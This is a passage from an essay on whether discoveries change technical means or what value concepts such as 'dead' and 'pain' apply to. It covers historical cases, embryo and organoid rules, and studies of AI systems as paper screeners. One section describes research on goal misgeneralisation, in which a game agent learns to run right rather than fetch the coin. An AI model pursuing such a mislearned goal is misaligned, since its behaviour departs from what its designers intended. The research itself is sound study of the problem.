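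In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related difficulty: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that as a technology spreads, people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and those who gain from it then resist attempts to control it.

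CFCs fit this description well. Regulators could easily have kept them out of spray cans before the industry existed, but nobody knew the gases could damage the ozone layer until 1974, when manufacturers were already selling billions of cans a year. The ventilator fits less well, because hardly anyone wanted to get rid of it once its effect on the concept of death became clear. Instead, the legal definition of death became hard to change. When American lawyers tried to revise it in 2021, hospitals, transplant organisations and every state had relied on it for decades.

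Collingridge's dilemma applies more to inventions than to discoveries about creatures that already exist. People had been boiling crabs for centuries before anyone tested whether the animals feel pain, so there was no early stage when the practice would have been easy to change. Researchers who suspect that a finding will affect how people treat such creatures can therefore wait for better evidence without making that treatment much harder to change, although the animals may suffer in the meantime.

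Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek argue in *Ethics from Within* (2018) that a technology can change the values people use to evaluate it. A forecaster who predicts its effects correctly may therefore still judge them by standards that its users will no longer hold. Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and display, to see what participants meant by "privacy". Many philosophers and lawyers define privacy as control over information, but the discussions also touched on what it is like to be in public and how people form memories, which that definition does not cover well.

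This method works only after people have something to discuss, but it can work before most of them own the product. It can show that people are having trouble applying a concept while the product is still fairly easy to change, but not which of the concept's new meanings will last.

### Three possible warning signs

The field of research is the simplest sign of which kind of discovery to expect, but an imperfect one. One might expect chemists and engineers to find new means, and people who study brains and behaviour to change what "pain" or "conscious" covers. That prediction is right for the research on crabs and the scans of unresponsive patients. It fails for the ventilator, which came from attempts to treat polio, and for Anand's first studies of newborns, which were about metabolism. It also produces many false positives, because most brain research has no effect on which creatures anyone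 thinks can feel pain.

Another sign is whether a finding concerns a cause of something people care about or the bearer of it, such as a creature that may be in pain. CFCs cause skin cancer, but the chemistry did not change anyone's view of cancer patients. The experiments on crabs concerned possible bearers of pain. The fentanyl trial concerned both, since it tested a drug and also gave evidence about the babies who received it. This sign classifies findings better than their field of research does, partly because it nearly restates the distinction. But a reader in 1985 could have seen that a study of stress hormones was about babies as bearers of pain only if they already suspected that the hormones had something to do with pain.

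It also fails for inventions that create a new kind of patient. In 1952 the ventilator only kept patients alive, and nobody had discovered anything about whether a patient was dead or alive.

The ventilator does show a third sign. It separated features that used to occur together, such as a heartbeat and a working brain. An engineer can check for this sign before finishing a device by listing the features people rely on when they apply a value concept and asking whether the device could preserve one without the others. Aeroplanes would have shown this sign too, because they let people use the air over a field without touching the ground.

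But the sign misses discoveries about pain in crabs and newborns. Researchers found that both had more of the features associated with pain than many people had assumed, but this didn't separate any features that usually occur together. The sign also gives false alarms. For example, the pill separated sex from pregnancy, but its main effect was to change the risks of sex. The table shows how each sign would have classified six cases.

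| Case | Field suggests | Cause or bearer suggests | Separation suggests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and ozone | Means | Means | Means | Means, though "harmful" came to cover spraying |
| The pill | Means | Means | Application | Mostly means, with a dispute over "treatment" |
| Ventilator | Means | Means | Application | Application, to "dead" |
| Hormones and fentanyl in newborns | Means | Both | Means | Both |
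| Experiments on crabs | Application | Application | Means | Application, to "pain" |
| Scans of unresponsive patients | Application | Application | Application | Application, to "conscious" |

No single sign is reliable in every case. A forecaster who predicted a change in a concept's application whenever a finding concerned a bearer or separated familiar features would have identified all four cases where such a change occurred, with one false positive, the pill. That is a good result, but the rule was made to fit these cases.

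### Why famous cases flatter a warning sign

The cases in the table are well known because people argued about them afterwards. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their three cases partly because other scholars had already discussed them. A list like this leaves out the many findings that looked as if they might disturb a concept but did not.

Testing a sign on equal numbers of each kind of discovery can make a poor sign look excellent. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 findings change what a value concept applies to. A sign correctly flags 9 of them, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99 findings. Only 9 of the 108 flagged findings, about 8%, are of the right kind. Now suppose a historian tests the same sign on 20 famous cases, 10 of each kind. It flags 9 cases correctly and 1 wrongly, so 90% of the flagged cases are of the right kind. The figure is higher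 because that kind makes up half of the historian's cases but only 1% of the 1,000 findings.

Hindsight also affects how people describe the cases. CFCs were safe to handle but dangerous to release, so one could say they separated two kinds of safety that people had expected to go together. Under that description, the sign predicts a change of application for CFCs too. Anyone who already knows the outcome can usually find a description under which the sign predicts it correctly.

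A fairer test would start with everything a few journals published in some past year. Raters would apply each sign to the abstracts without knowing what followed, and other people would judge which papers changed what a value concept covers. It would be hard to find raters who know enough to understand a 1985 paper on newborns but have not heard what happened next. The alternative is to record judgments about today's papers and check them years later.

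### When people widen a concept without a discovery

Forecasting the verdict is also difficult because people sometimes apply a concept more widely even though nobody has learned anything new about the cases. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments that tested this. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue end. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots, and this group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

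Students still widened their concept of blue when they were warned, told to be consistent or offered money. In the second experiment, which included 39 students, the researchers told the second group that blue dots would become less common. In the third, which included 91, they told some students to answer consistently, and promised some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. In the researchers' statistical model, the shift was smaller among students who could win money than among those who got no special instruction, but larger among those who were only told to be consistent.

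The last experiment is the most relevant to value concepts. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments, as if they were on an ethics board. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. At first a third of the proposals were unethical. For half of the students, that share later fell to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. The researchers did not test whether warnings or money would prevent this shift, so the finding that people widen a concept even when warned comes only from the experiments with dots.

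Levari and colleagues think widening a concept is sometimes right and sometimes a mistake. A shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when there are no yellow ones left, but a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, people may come to regard milder acts as harmful because the worst ones have become rare, and someone who attributes the change to a recent discovery could be wrong. One could check whether opinions changed more among people who had learned of the discovery or among people who no longer encountered the worst cases.

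A panel looking for application-changing discoveries might drift in the same way. If it reviews hundreds of ordinary findings in a row, it may start to flag findings it would not have flagged at the beginning.

It might also do the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between these results. People who are corrected after each answer tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target, while people who get no corrections tend to report it too readily. A panel on value concepts would rarely get quick or uncontroversial feedback, so widening may be the greater risk, though this is a guess based on experiments with dots.

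The effect also does not always appear. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments in which it appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's. They also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories and found the reverse of the human pattern. When one category was rare, the network correctly classified only 61% of its members, but all members of the common category. They conclude that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce the effect, and that people's expectations about a subject may affect whether it appears.

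### Ethical forecasts that nobody has scored

No published study seems to directly measure how well people can tell the two kinds of discovery apart in advance. Such a study would need to collect dated judgments about particular findings, then check later whether each finding changed means, what a value concept applies to, both or neither.

Ethicists try to foresee moral problems in research. In *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (2020), Luciano Floridi and Andrew Strait review six methods for predicting ethical issues while a technology is still in research or development. *Embedding ethics in synthetic life research* describes one attempt to foresee such issues, which covered all 10 studies in a programme that aims to create life from molecules that copy themselves. Experts identified and assessed 12 ethical issues using the Delphi method, in which participants give their opinions over several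 rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others said.

The programme was a sensible place to look for conceptual problems, because something that copies itself but lacks other features of living things would be a hard case for the word "alive". But a list of 12 issues does not show how many of them will arise or how many others the experts missed. People can judge that only after the research has had its effects.

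Impact statements have similar limits. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to describe the wider effects of their work, including harmful ones. Authors already had their results when they wrote these statements, so the statements cannot show whether they could have foreseen the finding. The statements could show whether researchers notice which concept a finding affects, but only if someone coded them for that and checked them again years later. Authors also have a reason to leave out anything that might worry reviewers, so they may have noticed issues that they did not mention.

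Technomoral scenarios are stories about how a technology and people's moral views might change each other. Researchers could check old scenarios against what happened, but nobody seems to have done this systematically. HLRS's *What is anticipatory ethics about?* says that neither Philip Brey, who proposed anticipatory technology ethics, nor later reviewers have evaluated how well any forecasting method performs. It doubts that the methods beat random guessing, partly because ethicists often have to forecast twice, first guessing a technology's unintended consequences and then what those consequences will lead to. This doubt is reasonable, but without data on the methods' accuracy, it is no better supported than confidence in them.

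Scenario writers can reply that they are not trying to predict. Arnaldi's *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* presents scenarios as a way to inform public debate about where a technology should go. Hopster suggests that designers could compare several moral futures and adjust a technology to make the better ones more likely. If they succeeded, the bad scenario would not come true, and it would be unfair to count that as a mistake. In the Institute for the Future's *Foresight Forensics*, a forecaster says the aim is to be "usefully wrong" and recalls that his first scenario, about Russia at the end of the Cold War, was wrong about everything.

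A scenario can be useful without coming true, but unless someone checks whether scenarios picked out the right concepts, nobody can tell whether they prepare people better than an informal conversation would. Conditional forecasts would be easier to score fairly. For example, the forecast that people will dispute the meaning of "parent" if artificial wombs come into use is wrong only if artificial wombs come into use and no dispute follows.

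In 2002, according to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright asked eight experts from different fields to grade 100 predictions about technology from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They graded each prediction independently on a five-point scale, and he averaged their grades. Experts could grade moral forecasts in the same way if they gave separate marks for the finding, the concept and the verdict. They would probably agree less about the marks for the concept, because they might disagree about whether "harmful" had acquired a new meaning or had only come to cover a new act.

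### Rules for embryo models and brain organoids

Researchers can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble early human embryos. They can also grow brain organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue in a dish. In both cases, people began writing rules before anyone had made something that most of them would call an embryo or a conscious being.

Embryo models separate features that used to occur together. Since 1990 British law has forbidden researchers to keep a human embryo in the laboratory past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's main axis), whichever comes first. A model has no fertilisation from which to count the days, and it can reach a stage of development faster than an embryo would, or skip stages altogether. It was therefore fairly easy to foresee that people would question what counts as an embryo.

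Deciding where to draw the line was harder. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) divided embryo models into two groups. "Integrated" models included the tissues that support an embryo, such as those that form the placenta, and might be able to develop further as a whole. Researchers needed a full ethical review to make these, but usually only had to report work on the simpler "non-integrated" models. In 2025 the society dropped this division. It now recommends that every three-dimensional model have oversight, a scientific reason for making it, and a fixed point at which to stop. It also banned growing models outside the body until they might be viable, and kept its ban on putting them into a womb.

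The society chose the right concept in 2021, but the feature it used to divide the cases lasted only four years. The rules that remain, such as the ban on transfer to a womb, do not require anyone to decide whether a model is an embryo.

Countries have also reached different decisions from much the same facts. In 2021 researchers in Melbourne reported a model called the iBlastoid, which resembles an embryo about five days old. Australian law defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop as far as the primitive streak, and the regulator decided that the law covered iBlastoids. In Britain, where the law did not clearly cover such models, scientists and ethicists published a voluntary code in 2024. Reading the two countries' laws would have helped a forecaster predict these outcomes more than studying the cells.

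With brain organoids, the question is whether the tissue can feel anything. The ISSCR said in 2021 that there was no evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids that would call for special review, but that researchers should watch for new ethical problems as organoids became more complex. This advice is conditional, so it doesn't require predicting how far the science will go. But the society did not specify what evidence would change its advice.

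The criteria that Birch and colleagues used for crabs and lobsters would be of limited help with organoids. Four of the eight concern an animal's behaviour, and an organoid in a dish has none. The anatomical criteria are easier to meet. In 2025 researchers at Stanford joined four organoids into a chain that resembles the pathway from human sensory nerves to the cortex, and it responded to capsaicin, which makes chillies burn. By itself that response shows only nociception. Someone who wanted to know whether a more elaborate version felt pain would have to decide which signs other than behaviour could count as evidence.

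## How well can AI systems tell the two kinds apart in advance?

Nobody knows how well an AI system would pick out the papers that change what a value concept covers. No published study seems to have given AI systems a set of findings and asked which change only means and which change how a concept applies. An AI system could, however, read every new paper on brain organoids, embryo models and crab nerves, which no committee has time to do.

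The closest work is *ProgressGym* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests that draws on nine centuries of historical text and 18 large language models. One test measures how well a system anticipates moral progress. A system could do well on it by extending past trends in people's values, without identifying any discovery or the concept it affected.

Researchers have tested AI systems on abilities the task would use, such as predicting experimental results, picking out morally relevant facts, and handling cases unlike those in their training data.

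### Predicting what an experiment will find

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs and neuroscientists could tell real abstracts from altered ones. Neuroscientists rewrote 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* so that each reported a different result, and participants had to pick the original from each pair. The researchers counted the version to which an LLM assigned the higher probability as its choice, instead of asking it to choose. The LLMs were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The human score rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people with the most expertise on each item.

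Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they had also been using the background and methods. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reported that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at this test. A system can evidently match results to methods without reading the way a scientist does. This doesn't make its predictions worse, but a high score is therefore weak evidence that the system could also explain why a result matters.

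Newer tests give the models less help. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, so that the answers would not be in the models' training data. Most require a number or a written answer rather than a choice between options. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, and experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%. The experts were much better at recognising which questions they could answer. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their stated confidence.

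In a still larger test, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. Given four possible mechanisms for an advance, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time. Asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, none of the six models scored above 53%, below the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored. Every model also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did.

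One of the questions is about a discovery that changes means. Researchers found that drugs with an unusual effect on the opioid receptor made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice, without adding to fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. The result came out in December 2025. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by that month, chose the wrong mechanism, and guessed November 2029 as the date.

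Forecasts this poor would be little help to someone in 1950 who wanted to know whether anybody would build a machine like the ventilator. But a system that screens published papers doesn't have to predict the findings, and one that answers conditional questions can take the finding as given. The high score on mechanisms is more relevant to these tasks, although it came from questions that listed the right answer. When the models had to propose a method themselves, the best scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposals matched what researchers had done. Similarly, a system that can choose "death" from a list of concepts might not name it when given a paper about treating polio.

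### Picking out the facts that matter

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can find the morally relevant features of a situation without being given a list of them. In the first experiment, six LLMs and some lay people answered questions about 12 short moral stories from existing datasets. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, knowing little about how each had been produced. Four of the models identified the relevant features better than the lay people did.

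Stories like these leave out most irrelevant details, so the writer has already done part of the work of identifying what matters. For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, and removed words that hinted at a moral judgment. This time, none of the models beat the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed by the most, with a score implying that a judge would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people.

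The comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used the first answer from each model. But they did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. More seriously, the study used only 12 stories, mostly about personal dilemmas, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

Some of the same researchers later got a more encouraging result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 computer-generated stories, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. They used a program to compare the meaning of the features each model listed. The average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, for lists about the same story, and 0.57 to 0.69 for lists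 about unrelated stories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but had little effect on what the list was about.

The study didn't compare the models with people, so it doesn't show that the newer models have overtaken lay people. Its test also gives a model credit for repeating its answer when nothing relevant has changed. As the researchers point out, a model that always gave the same generic list would get a perfect score. The test doesn't measure whether a model changes its answer when a small detail does matter, which a screener also has to do.

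Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested something closer to this. They reworded 30 moral scenarios, changing only a few words but greatly altering the meaning. In one, a person closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. In the new version, the neighbour is an elderly mosquito. People's average rating of the act rose from −2.36, on the immoral side of the scale, to 1.22. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose only from −3.47 to −3.28.

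Changing the victim mattered a lot to people because it changed which creature the act affected, and evidence about who can suffer matters for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini did respond to some other changes, such as rating copying a classmate's notes as less bad than copying answers in an exam. It is a small, older model, and a current one might well respond to the mosquito. A good test would include both kinds of change, so that a system could not pass by ignoring small details or by reacting to all of them.

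Agreement with people about familiar cases is not enough either, because a model that reaches the same verdicts for different reasons can disagree with people when those reasons favor different verdicts in a new case. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five LLMs and two groups of people about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people, but they described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

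*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating whether LLMs have moral competence and what they write about moral situations as separate questions. The second matters more for screening, because a system that lacked concern for crabs could still be useful if it reliably recognised which papers about crabs bear on pain.

### When a concept's features come apart

An AI system may also encounter a case unlike any of the examples it learned a concept from. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem model splintering, which happens when conditions change so much that earlier definitions and concepts are no longer valid. The paper argues that almost every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together, and that the label no longer fits well when those features stop occurring together.

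In their main example, an AI police force that had learned to define death as the heart stopping would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Model splintering is broader than the ontological crisis that de Blanc described, because it can result from a change in the world as well as from a change in how an agent models it.

Franklin and colleagues' solution is to extend a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They call this concept extrapolation, or value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a goal. This is a reasonable aim, but the definition doesn't specify which part of the meaning to preserve when not all of it can be kept. If a body on a ventilator heals and grows without a working brain, calling it dead preserves the link between death and the permanent loss of consciousness, while calling it alive preserves the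 link between life and a functioning body. Franklin and colleagues say that people have generally updated their definition of death to brain death, but the American lawyers who tried to revise the legal definition in 2021 could not agree on the details.

The account also fits only some of the discoveries that change what value concepts apply to. It covers the ventilator, but not the experiments on crabs, because those didn't separate any features that used to occur together.

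Franklin and colleagues also explain how a system can extend a concept wrongly without warning. Suppose a program is trained to distinguish wolves from foxes using pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may instead learn to distinguish mostly white pictures from mostly green ones, because that is the simplest difference between them. It would then answer "fox" for a wolf on grass, just as it would for a real fox. Similarly, a program that seemed to detect pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, had learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition, so it was useless for finding untreated patients.

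### An experiment with a moving coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested concept extrapolation in a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the rewards fitted two goals equally well: getting the coin and going right. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave the agents no further rewards.

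A standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the new levels, barely better than the 55.5% for a program that always moved right. The agent often ran past the coin and got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall.

The researchers' own agent first explored 50 of the new levels. Their algorithm compared what it had seen there with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to the coin and the right-hand end. The agent could then show a person one picture for each goal and ask which was correct. After someone chose the coin, the agent trained for that goal in the new levels and got the coin 71.7% of the time. Another version that tried to satisfy both goals without asking anyone got it 65.4% of the time.

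This shows that a system can discover that its training left its goal ambiguous, and that one answer from a person can resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as solving the CoinRun challenge, but the better agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They don't report a score for an agent that received rewards in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many of those misses were due to the game's difficulty. They tested the proprietary algorithm in only one game.

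The game is also easier than a real value concept in two ways. First, the researchers put the agent into new levels and let it collect examples before it had to propose any goals, whereas a screener would have to notice the one paper in thousands that describes a new kind of case. Second, the person who chose between the pictures knew the right answer, because the designers had always wanted the coin. If a system asked biologists whether "embryo" means something that came from fertilisation or something that could develop into a baby, they might not know which they had meant, so the system could find a real ambiguity that asking them would not resolve.

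### Does wide reading make up for missing judgments?

The strongest reason to use AI systems as screeners is that relevant papers can appear in unexpected places. A pain researcher might never have seen Anand's early work on newborns' metabolism, but a system that covered both subjects could have connected the hormone findings with research on pain. Such a system could also compare a new medical technique with old philosophical arguments. It might have flagged, before most surgeons thought about it, that the difference between "irreversible" and "permanent" matters for restarting a donor's circulation.

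An AI system can also assess each paper in a separate conversation, where it has no earlier papers to compare with the current one. This should prevent the kind of drift that Levari and colleagues found in people who judged hundreds of items in a row.

An AI system might also make different mistakes from people. Luo and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.15) between how hard abstracts were for neuroscientists and how hard they were for an LLM. A person and an AI system working together might therefore catch more than either would alone. Adding more AI systems would probably help less, because the correlation between one LLM and another was 0.75.

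The main objection is that these systems learned value concepts from human judgments, and there may be no judgments to learn from for a new kind of case. In 1950 nobody had written about whether a patient with a heartbeat but no working brain was dead, because no hospital had such patients. A model trained on the texts of that year, many of which linked a heartbeat with life, might have classified such a patient as alive without flagging the case as new. Readers could easily have mistaken the classification for an ordinary medical fact.

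People in 1950 had learned the word from the same cases, so they could have made the same mistake. But the anaesthetists who later looked after these patients had to decide whether to switch off the ventilator, which gave them a reason to question the word. A system that summarises papers has no such reason unless someone asks it to look for these problems.

LLMs could still plausibly recognise an unsettled case that nobody has described before, because they learn from arguments as well as verdicts. Their training data include discussions of why death matters and of what people should do when a definition stops working. None of the studies above tests whether LLMs can do this. Kilov and colleagues' stories, for example, concern familiar moral problems such as harm, cheating and betrayal.

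Wide reading also doesn't guarantee that a system will notice what matters in a particular paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with the judgments of 45 scientists. Almost 94% of the points GPT-5.4 raised were good, but it raised only 27% of the points humans had listed. Two Claude Opus models raised 38–39% of those points, but a smaller share of the points they made, 71–76%, were good. A system that misses most of what experts notice about a paper's methods may also miss the paper's significance for a value concept, though noticing each takes a different skill.

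### How many flags would be right?

If application-changing findings are rare, most of even a good screener's flags would be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 findings are application-changing, and a screener catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 9 of the 10, along with about 500 of the other 9,990, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right.

The best way to improve this figure is to reduce false flags. If the screener wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other findings, it will make about 10 false flags, and 47% of its flags will be right. Catching all 10 application-changing findings would hardly help if the screener still wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, because just under 2% of its flags would be right.

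Real screeners do much worse than this on a related task. Scientists often use LLMs to decide which papers to include in a review of the evidence on a question. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes an experiment with 515 prompts on four medical reviews. The models found 83.6% of the relevant papers, but only 18.5% of the papers they selected were relevant. The best prompt found 72.2% of the relevant papers and wrongly accepted 33.9% of the others. The last row of the table applies this prompt's error rates to the 10,000 invented findings.

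| Screener | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two screeners like the first, with independent errors, that must both flag a finding | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Catches 72.2%, wrongly flags 33.9% | 7 | 3,387 | 0.2% |

People who run these reviews can write down what makes a paper relevant, such as the disease and treatment it studies. It is harder to say what makes a finding relevant to the concept of pain, so there is no obvious reason to expect a lower rate of false flags.

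A list might still be worth having even if fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Someone would read 509 papers instead of 10,000 and find 9 of the 10 important ones. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which gives advice on testing LLM screeners, argues that wrongly excluding a relevant paper usually does more damage than including an irrelevant one, which only wastes a reader's time. The same is probably true here as long as a reader checks each flag carefully, though readers may stop being careful after 50 false alarms in a row.

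Using two screeners helps only if they make different mistakes. The third row assumes that their errors are independent, which is unlikely for two LLMs if they tend to find the same items difficult. A developer could also reduce false flags by keeping only the flags a system is most confident about. In Luo and colleagues' test, models were more often right when they gave one abstract a much higher probability than the other. But in Sehwag and colleagues' test, the confidence that models reported in words was almost unrelated to whether they were right. It might therefore be better to use a model's internal probabilities, if they are available, than to ask it how sure it is.

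### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use findings published after a model's training data ends, with web search switched off, so the model could not have read about their effects. The date matters even for recent papers. *Reconstruction* (2026) tested whether AI systems can recover a paper's idea from the earlier work it cites. Claude Opus 4.8 scored an average of 15.4 for papers up to the end of January 2026 and 12.0 for later ones. The earlier papers may have been easier for other reasons, but a test that combined the two groups could make a model look better at prediction than it is.

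The organisers would then need a rule for labelling the findings, which they should publish before anyone takes the test. They might count a finding as application-changing if it gives people who accept a concept's usual conditions a reason to be more or less confident that the concept applies to a case they could already describe. The rule should list the concepts and leave out verdicts on acts, such as "harmful" and "permissible". It should also cover how to treat inventions like the ventilator, which create a new kind of case.

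People who are not taking the test should apply the rule independently of one another, labelling each finding as about means, application, both or neither, and the organisers should report how often they agree. The organisers could also label the findings again after five or ten years, based on what people did in response. The first set of labels would test whether a system can work out what a finding implies, and the second would test whether it can predict how people will respond. The two sets could differ without either being wrong.

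The system should name the concept and the case for every finding it flags. Otherwise it could get credit for flagging a paper on crab nerves just because the paper mentions animals. It should also report whether the usual conditions for the concept settle the case or leave it open. Some test items should be cases the labellers consider open, so that the test can measure how often a system extends a concept without reporting that it has done so.

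Experts should judge the same items as the AI systems, with the same information. The test would need both scientists from the relevant fields and people who study ethics, since a biologist may understand an experiment better while an ethicist notices what it means for a concept. The organisers should use all the experts' answers, not just the best ones, and compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as flagging every paper about a creature that might feel pain. Overall accuracy would be a misleading score, because if only 10 findings in 10,000 changed what a value concept applies to, a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time.

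Collecting enough examples to test a screener would be difficult. If a screener caught 9 out of 10 application-changing findings, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. A sample with 100 such findings would give a much better estimate, but at one finding per 1,000 papers, labellers would have to read 100,000 papers to find them.

Researchers could get evidence sooner by writing pairs of abstracts that differ in one important detail, as Luo and colleagues did with results and Schröder and colleagues did with moral scenarios. In one version, an injured crab might give up a preferred shelter to reach a painkiller, and in the other it might do so only when the painkiller also smelled of food. The first result would be better evidence that crabs feel pain. Other pairs could differ only in details that don't matter, such as the colour of the tank. Invented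 abstracts could show within weeks whether a system responds to the right details, but not how often it would find real discoveries.

Another way to test this would be to use models trained only on old texts. Unlike most experts alive today, a model trained only on texts from before 1985 would have no information about how the research on newborns turned out, and its developers could check its answers against what later happened. Its score would be weak evidence about current systems, which have far more text to learn from, and the developers would have to make sure the training data contained no later documents.

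## What should be done when the kind of a discovery is unclear?

People who cannot tell which kind of discovery a finding is may mistakenly treat it as a technical result when it bears on what "pain" or "dead" applies to, or unnecessarily consult ethicists when it only makes something cheaper.

After the first mistake, people apply a value concept to a new case, or withhold it, although nobody has decided that they should. Hospital software that treats a heartbeat as a sign of life would list an organ donor as alive again once surgeons restarted the heart with a pump. People can withhold a concept in the same way. In 1994 five American medical societies stated in joint guidance that patients in a persistent vegetative state could not feel pain because they lacked the necessary activity in the cortex. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) accepts that this view was reasonable but objects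 that the societies stated it without qualification when the search for the brain basis of consciousness had barely begun. A doctor who read the guidance would not have known that anyone had made a choice about these patients.

Birch also describes the harm such a mistake can cause. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when brain inflammation left her unresponsive for about five months. The staff presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she reported that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of having her airway suctioned.

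The second mistake mostly causes delay. If a board spends a month asking whether a longer-lasting painkiller changes the meaning of "pain", patients wait a month for the drug unless doctors can use it in the meantime. In that case, the mistake wastes only the board's time.

### When a finding is worth flagging

Weather forecasters have a rule for a similar choice. A council that salts its roads pays for the salt whether or not they freeze. If it leaves them unsalted, it pays nothing on a mild night and a great deal, in accidents, on a freezing one. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, sets out these expenses in a table: C for acting, whatever the weather does, L for failing to act when the event occurs, and 0 for failing to act when it does not. If p is the probability of the event, acting costs C and not acting costs p × L on average, so one should act when:

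p > C / L

For a research finding, p is the probability that it is application-changing, C is the cost of reviewing it, and L is the loss from missing it. With invented values of C = 1 and L = 200, the threshold for p is 1/200, or 0.5%. The table applies these values to the 10,000 findings from the screening calculation, 10 of which were application-changing.

| Policy | Reviews | Misses | Total cost |
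|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Review what a good screener flags (1.8% of flags right) | 509 | 1 | 709 |
| Review what a poor screener flags (0.2% of flags right) | 3,394 | 3 | 3,994 |

The good screener is worth using even though only 1.8% of its flags are correct, because that share is above the threshold. The poor screener's share is below the threshold, so reading its flags is worse than ignoring the problem.

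A screener's value also depends on how common the findings are. CAWCR notes that a forecast does best relative to a perfect one when C / L equals the event's usual frequency. Here that would happen if a miss cost 1,000, since reviewing nothing and reviewing everything would then both cost 10,000. The good screener would achieve 85% of a perfect screener's saving, compared with 65% when a miss costs 200.

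These totals assume that reviewers recognise every application-changing finding they read. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, adjust the weather rule for people who ignore warnings. If people act on a warning with probability q, its expected cost is qC + (1 − q)pL. A constant q below 1 makes warnings less useful but doesn't change the threshold, because people who ignore a warning don't pay for protection either. But a reviewer who overlooks the problem in a paper has still spent time reading it, so if reviewers overlooked half of the application-changing findings they read, the threshold would double to 1%, which the good screener would still pass. If many false flags made reviewers overlook even more, it would be better to flag fewer papers.

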